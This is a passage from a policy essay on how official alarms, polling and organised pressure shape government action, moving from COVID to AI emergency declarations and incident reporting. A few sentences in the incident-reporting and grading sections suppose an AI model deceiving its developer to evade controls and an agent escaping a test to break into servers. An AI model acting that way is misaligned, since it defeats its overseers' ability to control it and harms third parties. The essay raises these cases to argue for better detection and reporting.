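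The statement of 11 March fits the dates much better, but Italy had already closed its schools and confined its population by then. On the evening of 11 March, Denmark announced that it would close its schools, President Trump announced a ban on most travel from continental Europe, and the American basketball league suspended its season. Politicians and sports officials can hardly have made all these decisions from scratch in the few hours after WHO's statement. The Director-General said that he used the word "pandemic" in response to the spread of the disease and the lack of action against it. Governments were responding to the same spread, so the closures could have followed his statement without resulting from it.

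There is better evidence that governments imitated one another. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines whether members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, responded to their own situations or to what other countries were doing. Almost 80% adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, even though their hospitals, populations and numbers of infections differed greatly.

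The study followed 36 countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020 and recorded when each adopted five nationwide policies: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement and running information campaigns. It used a statistical model to estimate how various conditions affected the daily rate of adoption. Each additional country in the same region that had already adopted a policy raised the rate by 32%, so three would make adoption on any given day about 2.3 times as likely (1.32³ ≈ 2.3). A country's own death rate was a poor predictor. Densely populated countries acted faster, and those with more hospital beds acted more slowly.

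Stronger democracies were slower to declare emergencies but more responsive to their neighbours' declarations. The study's coefficients imply that one more neighbour declaring an emergency raised the rate of declaration by about 20% in a country one standard deviation below the average democracy score, and by about 55% in a country one standard deviation above it. One possible reason is that once similar countries have taken a drastic measure, an elected government finds it easier to defend doing the same and harder to defend doing nothing. This resembles a threshold cascade, such as a riot in which each person joins once enough others have.

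Neighbouring countries also share travellers and viruses, so they may have closed at similar times because they faced similar danger. The main model included each country's own deaths but not deaths in neighbouring countries. A French minister who watched Italian hospitals fill up had good reason to act even if no other government had acted. Sebhatu and colleagues found a weaker effect when they counted adoptions across the whole OECD instead of the region. This could mean that governments copy their neighbours most closely, or that the disease was spreading regionally.

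The crisis in Italy's hospitals probably did a great deal to change what other governments expected to happen in their own countries. China's outbreak had been larger, but many Western officials regarded it as distant and doubted that a democracy could lock down a region. By 11 March Italy had reported more than 800 deaths, and doctors in its wealthy European health system were describing shortages of intensive-care beds. Italy was also the first country in Europe to order everyone home, which gave other governments a policy to copy, so the effect of its hospital crisis is hard to separate from the effect of its lockdown.

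Forecasts added to the pressure on governments to act. On 16 March, researchers at Imperial College London published a simulation that became one of the studies political decision-makers cited most, according to Sebhatu and colleagues. Britain issued its stay-at-home order a week later.

Closures were also visible to everyone, which made it common knowledge that the situation was serious. The statement of 11 March may have had the same effect, which is the most plausible way it contributed. Sebhatu and colleagues added a variable for the period after 11 March, and their main results did not change. But the variable overlapped so much with their measures of adoption that they left it out of the main analysis, so their study does not establish how much the statement contributed.

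There is therefore strong evidence that the PHEIC alone did not bring about the closures, and fairly good evidence that governments influenced one another. It is not known whether events in March would have gone differently if the WHO had not used the word "pandemic". The 30 January declaration may still have had less visible benefits, such as prompting health ministries to order tests and protective equipment earlier.

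### What lasted

Most closures ended as the danger receded. The lasting international changes came later and were far less demanding. Besides adding a new alert level, the 2024 amendments require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a committee that helps governments carry out the regulations but cannot punish a country that fails to report an outbreak.

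The WHO Pandemic Agreement was supposed to fill larger gaps. Governments agreed to negotiate it in December 2021, and the World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC. It covers prevention, health workers, research and the supply of medical products. Manufacturers that join its system for sharing pathogens would receive samples and genetic data, and in return are expected to set aside part of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO to distribute during a pandemic.

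But governments could not agree on how the sharing system would work and left the details to an annex. Countries could not sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex, and the agreement would take effect only after 60 countries had ratified it. It gives WHO no power to enforce it and states that WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. The United States, which had announced in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO, did not take part. The Pandemic Agreement also relies on the existing regulations for declaring an emergency, so it doesn't solve the problem of governments delaying action after an emergency is declared.

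In some places the pandemic left governments with fewer emergency powers than before. By late 2021 about half of US states had passed laws that limited what health officials or governors could do in a future outbreak. Burdensome emergency action can therefore produce opposition, as well as institutions, that outlasts the emergency.

### Who could declare an AI emergency

No international official has the authority to declare an AI emergency as the WHO Director-General can declare a health emergency. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to assess evidence. The UN Secretary-General can bring any threat to international peace before the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto a resolution.

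National governments could act faster, mostly with laws written for other purposes. An American president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, but the declaration only activates powers that Congress has granted in other laws, many of which concern war or foreign trade. A declaration might help to stop a foreign company from renting American computers, but it isn't an obvious legal basis for ordering an American company to switch off a model.

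Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it without anyone first declaring an emergency. The Commission would probably need to prepare carefully before using this power, since a company could challenge the decision in court. A model would also be very hard to recall if its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, were already on thousands of private computers.

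Past pandemic alarms suggest that an AI declaration with no powers or plans attached would achieve little. The H1N1 announcement of June 2009 had immediate effects mainly because governments had already signed vaccine contracts with terms that depended on it. An AI declaration could work the same way if governments agreed in advance that it would, for example, give inspectors access to a company's logs or require cloud providers to preserve records of an AI agent's actions.

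### Incident reports and the limits of what outsiders can see

An official would need information to declare an AI emergency, and several governments now require companies to provide it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the Chinese rules with those in Europe and the United States. The table lists the European and US reporting deadlines described in the paper alongside the deadline for reporting disease outbreaks.

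| Rules | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Governments | 24 hours after assessing a possible PHEIC |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier AI developers | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
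| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | 72 hours for safety incidents |

The European code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show another way that they meet the AI Act's binding requirements. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to keep quiet. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect at the start of 2027.

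These deadlines are short enough for an emergency, but the definitions may cause more trouble. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody gets hurt, the company must generally report the incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers might not meet that definition. A company would also have to decide whether the risk had materially increased, so the most informative near misses could go unreported.

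Governments have a similar incentive to hide outbreaks, but outsiders have more ways to detect them. Patients go to hospital, travellers carry the infection abroad, and foreign laboratories can identify the virus. In 2019, WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak from public sources within a day of the city alerting its hospitals. With AI, the evidence is often only in the developer's logs, so reporting duties matter more than they do for disease and are harder to enforce.

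### China's emergency plans and the channel with Washington

China has gone further than most major governments in treating AI as a possible source of emergencies. Its national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that requires monitoring and prevention. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

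The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also follow the four phases of China's general emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Under the guidelines, a company should prepare for incidents, monitor its models' inputs and outputs, act quickly in an emergency, and review its own performance afterwards. Officials already know this routine from floods and epidemics, so they would not need to invent a procedure for an AI emergency.

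Zhang and colleagues find that, in practice, Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They consider the measures for preventing catastrophes underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to specific safeguards that would apply if a model crosses a threshold. TC260 has named loss of control as a risk, but in a non-binding framework. China's emergency system therefore covers AI, but the country has little experience of how this would work.

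On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American AI agent attacks a Chinese network and Beijing has to decide whether Washington ordered it. But unlike the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, a channel does not by itself oblige either government to report anything. On the four-step scale, it counts as a voluntary commitment until the two governments agree on duties or create an institution with staff and money to run it.

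### Grading AI incidents by phase

A single alarm forces officials to choose between declaring an emergency and saying almost nothing. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose a graded system in which panels of experts would assign each type of AI incident to one of six phases:

1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has observed an incident, which may only mean that nobody has detected one.
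2. **Rare occurrence.** Incidents appear now and then, without sustained growth.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated.** Incidents increase faster than use of the technology, and no effective controls exist.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated.** Incidents remain frequent, and attempts to reduce them have failed.
5. **Endemic and mitigated.** Incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe.
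6. **Rare and mitigated.** Controls work well, though some risk remains.

Each phase would have suitable policies, from monitoring for early signs to mandatory reporting and audits. An incident type could also move back to an earlier phase, for instance if criminals found a way around a safeguard.

The proposal relies on experts because incident counts are misleading. A count can rise because a technology has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested in it. Suppose self-driving cars have 10 reported crashes in a year when they travel 1 million miles, and 20 in a year when they travel 4 million. Reported crashes have doubled, but the rate has halved from 10 to 5 per million miles.

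Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to test how well public reports reflect reality, because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. They examined 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news coverage. Reports arrived 170 days late on average, and 57% of months had no incidents. Even after correcting the data for delays, use and media attention, they judged that statistical models alone could not determine the risk. Experts who knew the industry could reach a useful judgement by combining the models with other evidence.

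Most AI harms have no measure as good as miles driven. Abraham and colleagues' other case is fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), where they estimated use partly from the popularity of software on a code-sharing site. They also describe how demand for authoritative statements can grow faster than the evidence. The AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later *The Guardian* reported the claim as a study's finding. A formal panel would at least have to explain how it reached its conclusion.

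The six phases suit frequent harms such as fraud and crashes, where experts can watch a trend. They are less useful for a severe loss of control, which might remain in the first phase until it happened. For that risk, the equivalent of an early case is a failed safeguard or an agent that escapes from a test, so a panel would have to grade these precursors as well as actual harm. The panel would need access to company records, and governments would have to decide beforehand what each level required. Otherwise, governments could do little even after a panel correctly raised the level, as most did in February 2020.

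## Public worry, political priority and organised pressure

Ministers learn from an official alarm that a risk has grown. Elected ministers also want to know how much ignoring it would hurt them politically, and for a long time ignoring AI seems to have done them little harm. In October 2026, 62% of American voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and threaten humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Yet politicians paid far more attention to AI in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Since the share of worried voters had hardly changed, something else must have made their worry matter more.

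### Why a worried majority may change nothing

People can fear a risk and still vote on other issues. Suppose a senator's state has 1,000 voters, and 620 of them think AI threatens humankind. Only 50 of the 620 would let the issue decide their vote, and 30 of those 50 already oppose her for other reasons, so ignoring AI puts 20 votes at risk. She also plans to close a hospital that 200 people use, and 100 of them would switch to her opponent over it. Closing the hospital therefore puts five times as many votes at risk as ignoring AI, although less than a third as many people are worried about it.

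Voters who do care about AI also need to see one party as better on it before the issue can guide their vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. More than half the public would therefore have no obvious reason to switch parties if they came to care more about AI.

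### Steady fear and rising priority

The two Reuters/Ipsos polls are only roughly comparable. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that in August 2025, 58% feared AI "could risk the future of humankind" and 20% did not. That poll surveyed 4,446 adults and had a margin of error of 1.5 points, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The October 2026 figure is for voters, and the question was worded differently. The four-point gap could reflect a small rise in fear or just the change in wording and respondents.

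The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reports that 61% of Americans already saw AI as a threat to humanity's future in May 2023. Three poll results between 58% and 62% over almost three and a half years suggest that the incidents and warnings of 2026 changed few people's minds.

AI's political priority changed much more. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. AI was then level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, which 61% picked.

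Other pollsters asked different questions. Politico asked how great the risk to humanity was, in a survey covered by The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people were concerned about it. Fox News asked voters how urgent regulation was. In an earlier Fox poll, described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), voters chose between caution and speed.

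| Date | Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Hill | 4,415 adults | Does AI threaten humanity's future? | 61% yes, 22% no |
| August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos, in Government Technology | 4,446 adults | Could AI risk the future of humankind? | 58% fear so, 20% do not |
| December 2025 | Navigator Research | Americans | Is AI a top-five issue? | 7% yes |
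| December 2025 | Fox News, in Balara | Registered voters | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% speed |
| May 2026 | Fox News | Registered voters | How urgent is government action on AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very |
| September 2026 | Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
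| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Americans | Are you concerned about a threat to human survival? | 73% yes |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | Voters | Could AI get out of control and threaten humankind? | 62% yes |
| October 2026 | Navigator Research | Americans | Is AI a top-five issue? | 21% yes |

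The wording of a question can change a poll result more than a year of news does. When Fox asked about AI alone, 77% called regulation extremely or very urgent, because they didn't have to choose between AI and other issues. A few months later, Navigator limited how many issues people could choose, and only 21% chose AI. The lower number is more useful for predicting what a legislature will do.

The Politico result also depends on which answers are counted. The 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Counting only the first two groups gives 37%. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher than both figures, possibly because people can sensibly be concerned about a 1% chance of extinction without calling it a moderate risk.

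Support for a pause varies in the same way. In the Politico poll, 48% of adults wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Respondents on the right favoured a pause by 44% to 40%. But when CNBC offered people the option of continuing "while Congress works on regulations", supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement preferred that to a pause by 55% to 27%, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). MAGA supporters are a narrower group than the political right, which may explain part of the difference, but the promise of regulation probably made continuing more attractive. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The polls therefore show firmer support for more regulation, which 66% of Navigator's respondents wanted, than for a halt.

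Americans' general opinion of AI has been less stable than their fear of catastrophe. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters three times whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. By July 2025 the split was 48% good to 28% bad, and by March 2026 it was even again, at 39% each. The steady fear of catastrophe therefore can't be explained only by Americans having fixed views about AI in general.

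The Reuters/Ipsos observation therefore holds up fairly well, with two reservations. A yes-or-no question does not measure intensity, so someone who was mildly worried in 2025 and very worried in 2026 would be counted the same both times. The rise in priority may also have little to do with fear of catastrophe. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, but that answer combined threats to humanity with scams, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The economy was chosen by 35%, as were effects on society such as fake content.

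### Whose attention Congress followed

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined what people said about AI unprompted, rather than in answer to a poll, and whether members of Congress then took up the subject. The study collected about 4.9 million public messages on Twitter (now X) that used the hashtag for AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keywords to sort the messages into three overlapping themes: innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (matters such as bias, accountability and safety) and competition (mainly with China).

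Schiff then compared the weekly totals. The table shows the change in Congress's messages in a week when public messages on the same theme were one standard deviation higher. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the public's and Congress's messages were unrelated, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Theme | Change in Congress's messages | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
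| All messages about AI | +22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +4% | 0.733 |

Congress had much less influence on the public, with a comparable rise in its messages associated with only 2% more messages from the public. A separate model, in which the public, Congress and the newspaper could influence one another over the following weeks, gave similar results. In that model, the public accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

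Members of Congress went from almost never mentioning ethics in their AI messages to mentioning it in about half of them in three years, while the share of the public's AI messages about ethics rose only from 5–6% to 8%. The members must have picked up their interest mostly from sources other than the public, such as researchers, campaign groups or each other.

The result for ethics is weaker evidence than it may seem. The estimated effect was 13%, and Congress sent so few messages each week that the analysis could have missed a real effect. People who use an AI hashtag are also an unusual sample of the public, probably with more enthusiasts than most. The models did not account for focusing events, which could have prompted both groups to write at once. Sending a message also does not commit a senator to act. The period ended before ChatGPT, when few voters thought about AI. Schiff cites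 the political scientist William Gormley's term "board room politics" for how officials and experts settle complicated issues that the public neglects. Any lead by the public is striking in those conditions, especially since Barberá and colleagues had found none for the general public across 100 policy topics.

### Two mobilisations without a disaster

Organised groups can sometimes get action on an issue before it becomes voters' top priority, by pressuring someone who can act alone. Molecular biologists did this in the 1970s, as did opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe in the 1990s, though in neither case had the technology caused a disaster.

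Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, and some worried that a modified strain might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. On 26 July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976, 698 days after the letter.

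A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding, so they count as binding for researchers who depended on that funding, but not for private companies. The guidelines were still in force two years later, so this case counts as a mobilisation on the four-step scale. NIH began to relax them in 1979 as evidence of safety accumulated.

The scientists who understood the risk also ran the experiments. They were few, knew one another, and got much of their funding from a single agency. They lost some months of research to the moratorium, but no sales. Critics have objected that the organisers confined the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, and that they regulated themselves partly to keep legislators away. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

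Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more success. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for riskier experiments. The city council had no expertise in genetics, but it had authority over activities in the city, and in July 1976 it suspended such experiments for three months while a citizen panel studied them. In February 1977 the council adopted its own safety law, which went further than NIH's rules.

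European campaigners had been organising against genetic engineering since the 1980s, and found their opportunity when American GM soya reached European ports in late 1996. The shipments mixed modified and ordinary beans, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating modified soya. Nobody had shown that the modified beans were harmful, but Europeans had recently learned not to rely on official assurances about food. In March 1996, after years of denials, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people.

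In April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. Campaigners such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also pressured supermarkets and food manufacturers. The British chain Iceland promised in March 1998 to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Larger companies held out until late April 1999, when Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé announced within days of each other that they would do the same. This looks like a threshold cascade. A supermarket loses little by selling GM food while all its rivals do, but once several have stopped, it risks losing customers to them.

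Five governments, including those of France and Italy, followed in June 1999, saying they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004.

The outcome in the United States shows that campaigning alone was not enough. The same companies sold the same seeds there and activists also opposed them, but by 1999 about half the soya American farmers planted was genetically modified. These farmers would have lost income from a ban, while most European farmers did not yet grow the crops. American shoppers had also not been through the mad cow scandal. In Europe, campaigners could draw on distrust of regulators and point out that the product offered shoppers no visible benefit.

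The biologists took 23 months to get from the letter to the guidelines, and the Europeans took about two and a half years to get from the first shipments to the blocked approvals. Governments negotiated the conventions that followed Chernobyl in five months. Organised pressure can apparently take the place of a disaster, but in these two cases it was slower. It also held attention for years, which a single event rarely does.

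### Data centres, jobs and children

Unlike Berg's colleagues, frontier AI developers have billions of dollars in revenue at stake and do not depend on a public research agency. The case of the Cambridge residents is a closer parallel, because AI companies need sites for the data centres that train and run their models.

Opposition to data centers is broad and crosses party lines. In August 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed having one built in their community, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). Political Wire reports that only 29% of MAGA supporters would accept one within ten miles of home, although most of them wanted AI development to continue. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser. Voters Slapped Data Centers With Limits* (2026) reports that thousands of people testified at local hearings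 and that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the November elections, when voters in many more places backed restrictions.

People worried about a data centre can object at a council meeting on a known date, and the council can refuse a permit, whereas people worried about losing control of AI have no obvious place to object. Neighbours share the expected noise and water use, so they have a reason to organise. They rarely have to give anything up, because they can keep using AI if the data centre is built elsewhere. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, found that a majority of Americans used AI at least once a day while viewing data centres overwhelmingly unfavourably.

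Few opponents of data centres seem to be thinking about AI itself. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports a poll of 1,000 adults who explained their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. Many of the others might be satisfied with a quieter, better-supplied data centre.

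Fear for jobs is even more widespread. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, described in *Over Half of Americans Fear AI Job Loss as Public Anxiety Rises*, found that 53% feared job losses in their own household. Job loss is a more personal worry than the fate of humankind, and trade unions already exist to act on it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, nearly the same share as wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

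Child safety campaigners can also point to identifiable victims, unlike campaigners on loss of control. Parents have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. In October 2025 California adopted a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Some politicians have tried to bring these groups together. On 15 September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who otherwise agree on very little, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams.

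### Money and the argument about China

AI companies have opposed binding rules with lobbying and campaign money. In 2025 they supported a proposal in Congress to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation, reports that the group started with $100 million and aimed to deter legislators from slowing AI down by copying the cryptocurrency industry's method of spending heavily against unfriendly candidates.

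ynet reports that groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million on the 2026 congressional elections, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's supporters. Much of the pro-regulation money came from inside the industry. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave about $40 million to organisations linked to Public First, a campaign network that shares its name with the London firm that conducted Politico's poll. The New York candidate Alex Bores lost his primary even though advocates of regulation spent $19 million supporting him and $8 million was spent against him.

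These totals probably understate the industry's influence. If a legislator drops a bill because she fears $5 million in hostile advertising, the money is never spent and so is not counted. Election figures also exclude ordinary lobbying, in which companies give officials drafts and technical advice that they would struggle to get elsewhere. Senator Chris Van Hollen alleges that technology investors backed Trump in return for "a free hand on AI policy". Van Hollen is a political opponent of Trump, and his accusation is hard to test because investors who expected light regulation from Trump had reason to support him without any deal.

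Candidates who are seen to take the money may now lose support for it. In a Hart Research poll reported by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo in *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*, 83% of likely Democratic primary voters in six states wanted presidential candidates to refuse donations from AI companies. A group that favours regulation hosted the event where the results were presented, and respondents were asked only about AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would vote on the issue.

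The industry's most effective argument may be that rules would let China take the lead. Trump has made the same case against slowing down. The argument is not especially popular. Slightly fewer than half of respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, and only 2 in 10 voters in a Fox poll chose speed over caution. But it may not need public support. Schiff found that the share of Congress's AI messages about competition grew from almost none to about a quarter between 2017 and 2019, with no sign that the public was leading the change. The argument appeals to officials responsible for national security, who can resist a rule without asking voters. Supporters of regulation can reply that some rules, such as incident reporting, would barely slow American companies, and that stricter ones could depend on China accepting the same limits.

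### Whether allies dilute the concern

Some people worried about catastrophe are wary of these alliances. Their allies want quieter data centres, protection for workers and safer chatbots, and a government can meet all these demands without making loss of control less likely. Politicians may then claim to have dealt with AI. Banning a data centre in one place may only move it elsewhere, and the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) mentions a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia. Cato, a think tank that favours limited government, regards data-centre restrictions as local land-use decisions that don't justify a national ban.

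An alliance with opponents of data centres could also turn AI safety into a partisan cause. In the poll reported by Talking Points Memo, those opponents preferred Democratic to Republican candidates for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%. Fear of catastrophe is more evenly spread: 17% on both the left and the right told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another Talking Points Memo article, *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, treats objections to data centres and fear of catastrophe as separate channels of opposition to the same industry. If they are separate, politicians could respond to one without responding to the other.

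The reply is that about three-fifths of the public have feared catastrophe since 2023, but little action has followed. ynet attributes the success of pro-regulation campaigns in 2026 to translating that fear into concerns about jobs, child safety and data centres. Allies who share these concerns bring members and give people a reason to vote, and some of the laws they want would also help address catastrophic risk. For example, requiring companies to have their models independently tested and to report serious incidents could protect teenagers from harmful chatbots and help regulators learn when an AI agent has escaped from a test.

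The objection is convincing for laws that cover only companion chatbots, and for data-centre bans unless they become common enough to limit computing power worldwide. It is much less convincing for rules on testing, reporting and legal liability, provided they also apply to models that companies use internally, where a loss of control could begin before any customer is involved. The American drug law of 1938 is an encouraging precedent. The bill began mainly with other aims, such as food standards and honest advertising, but after the elixir deaths Congress used it to require evidence of safety.

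## When alarm speeds a technology up or overshoots

The 1938 drug law restrained the industry that had caused the alarm. Governments can act just as quickly to speed a technology up, or to take a precaution that does more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent. After the Soviet Union launched a satellite in 1957, the United States joined a space race. In 1976 it vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

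### Sputnik and the race into space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Specialists knew that the Soviet Union and the United States were both preparing satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific cooperation. But many Americans never imagined the Soviets would be first, according to *The Sputnik surprise*, a short history by DARPA, the American military research agency. The satellite alarmed people, though it harmed nobody, because a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

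| Day | Date | American response |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | 31 January 1958 | The army launches Explorer 1, the first American satellite |
| 126 | 7 February 1958 | The Defense Department creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA |
| 333 | 2 September 1958 | President Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and languages |
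| 362 | 1 October 1958 | The civilian space agency, NASA, opens |

These measures easily pass the two-year check. By 1966 NASA was spending $5.9 billion a year, or 4.4% of the federal budget, according to the Science History Institute's *Sputnik Fever*.

Much of the response to Sputnik was ready beforehand. NASA's *Historical Resources* says Sputnik led directly to the agency's creation, but Congress built NASA out of an existing body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) says school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade and professional societies were waiting for a chance to act. Politicians also had their own reasons to hurry. According to a history in American Heritage, Senators Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy used the satellite to undercut Eisenhower's popularity and pushed an agenda of science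 and education.

Sputnik led to a race because Americans saw the Soviet lead in rockets as the danger. If they had seen the rockets themselves as the danger, the obvious remedy would have been a treaty limiting long-range missiles. Countries later agreed to some restraint in space, but the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, did not open for signature until January 1967, more than nine years after the launch.

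### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

Some writers think AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go had a similar effect on China. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called Ke's defeat China's "Sputnik moment". Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's match. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

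The best direct evidence that the Go defeats influenced China's AI plan is thin. In a *New York Times* interview relayed by Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the defeats played a role. In *China*, an excerpt from his book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee points out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke resigned his last game. He also writes that investors responded to the plan by putting record sums into Chinese AI companies, which attracted 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, though the plan came out more than halfway through that year.

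Fifty-four days is also very little time to write a national plan. Experts from across the bureaucracy drafted this one, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, and Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year programme for AI in May 2016. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explained the plan without mentioning Go. Creemers called it a product of central planning and "not a moonshot", because it listed many objectives with little indication of how to reach them. His co-authors saw it as an attempt by the declining Ministry of Science and Technology to stay relevant by linking AI to nearly all its other programmes.

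The match against Ke therefore cannot have started the work, though it may have made the plan easier to promote. Lee Sedol's defeat, sixteen months before the plan, is a more plausible influence, but nobody has shown how much it mattered. Besides calling for speed, the plan promised laws, ethical norms and safety supervision for AI, which Creemers and his colleagues considered unusually farsighted.

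### The epidemic that never came

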